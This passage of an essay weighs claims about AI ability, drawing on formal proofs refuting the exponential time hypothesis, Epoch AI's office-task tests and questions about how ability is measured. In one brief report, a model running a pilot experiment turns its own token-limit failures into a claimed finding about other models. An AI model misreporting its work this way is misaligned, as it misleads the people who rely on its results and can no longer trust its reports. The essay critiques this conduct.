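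The proofs count less against Bender and colleagues, who had granted that a model could succeed at manipulating form, and a formal proof is as pure a case of that as there is. The proofs also don't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself, because the system, like AlphaGo, was given a great deal of computation at the moment of use. One result took fourteen million tokens, which is roughly ten million words, or a hundred long novels.

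The theorem's practical value is a separate question. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's version to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the variant that achieves the main bound, the formula needs at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that fits into a computer, that variant is no faster than brute force. Even so, the hypothesis is false, and the many results that relied on it have lost their support.

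### Office work that no model did well enough

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

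They count 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily.

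Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of ability, and none met the employee standard either.

The result is less sweeping than it sounds. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always consist of tasks they fail. The test also applies the standard of one small organisation with its own style, which a capable outsider might not meet either. Still, the errors in the pilot experiment and the chart would count as errors by any organisation's standard.

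Extrapolating from AlphaGo to language models works poorly, because language models have surpassed people at some hard tasks but fallen short of competent staff at ordinary ones. The word "predictor" can't explain either the successes or the failures, since it applies equally to both.

### How much a checkable goal explains

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a research article is. The obvious explanation is that models excel where success can be checked, because they can practise there and a checker can pick the one good attempt out of many. Other evidence from Epoch supports this. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning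 more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

The two kinds of work also count success differently. A mathematician needs one correct proof, and a thousand failed attempts cost only computation. An article has to meet all of its requirements at once. If it has m of them and the model meets each independently with probability q, the chance that the whole piece passes is qᵐ. With ten requirements, this gives:

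| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole piece passes |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The table shows how a model can satisfy most of a rubric and still almost never finish a job, although real requirements are not independent. It also suggests that the last part of the improvement may look sudden.

The possibility of checking a result helps only if a model's training or the surrounding software makes use of it. GPT-6 Astra's mistake was easy to check, since anyone could have counted the 22% of runs that returned nothing, but nobody had set up the check, and the model misread what it saw. General models also played chess badly, even though the result of a game is perfectly checkable.

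People also did part of the mathematical work before the models began, by stating the conjectures precisely and deciding that they mattered. One of Epoch's tasks, by contrast, was to plan a research project. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Yuen found the account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

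The comparison is also flawed because Anthropic's algorithm came from an unreleased research model, while Epoch tested publicly available models such as Fable 5.2. A fair experiment would give one model the same office tasks twice, once with an automatic check on each requirement and unlimited retries, and once without. If the gap to the employee standard nearly closed with the checks, checkability would be most of the explanation. If the model kept failing even with the checks, it probably lacks knowledge of the job or the judgment to do it.

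### Questions for a claim about ability

The game programs looked superhuman or mediocre depending on who measured them and how. Five questions account for most of the differences, and they apply just as well to a statement such as "AI is now better than people at mathematics", which many readers might take from the October results:

| Question | Where it mattered in the games | Answer for the October proofs |
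|---|---|---|
| Better than whom? | One chess network had a rating of 2,895 against people and 2,299 against programs | Everyone who had tried these particular problems |
| Under what conditions? | Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap | People had stated the problems exactly, and the companies chose which results to announce |
| With what search or tools? | AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without | 14 million tokens for the 3-SAT algorithm |
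| On average or at worst? | KataGo beat professionals and lost to a novice-level adversary | Neither; these are best cases |
| Who or what checks success? | The rules of Go decide the winner | Lean checks the proofs, and experts check what they mean |

The answers about conditions and averages weaken the claim most. We can't tell from an announcement of solved problems how many others the models tried and failed to solve. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the parallel repetition problem about a month before OpenAI's proof, and it made little progress. To show that models are better than mathematicians in general, someone would need to give both the same list of problems, fixed in advance, and count the failures on each side.

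In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) is equally specific about a broader claim. He asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with people. His answer is "almost", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Measuring only its average performance would miss those parts.

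The question about checks is older than computer games. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. It tapped out the right answers with a hoof, but it was watching the people around it, who unknowingly relaxed when the count was right. Hints in a user's questions can lead a language model to the right answer in the same way. Anthropic states that nobody intervened while the model worked on 3-SAT, which rules this out for the core algorithm. Nobody had the answer beforehand either, so no hint could have contained it.

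Given these answers, the narrower claim is that in October 2026, language models using a great deal of computation solved several precisely stated problems that no mathematician who tried them had solved, and that a computer checked the proofs.
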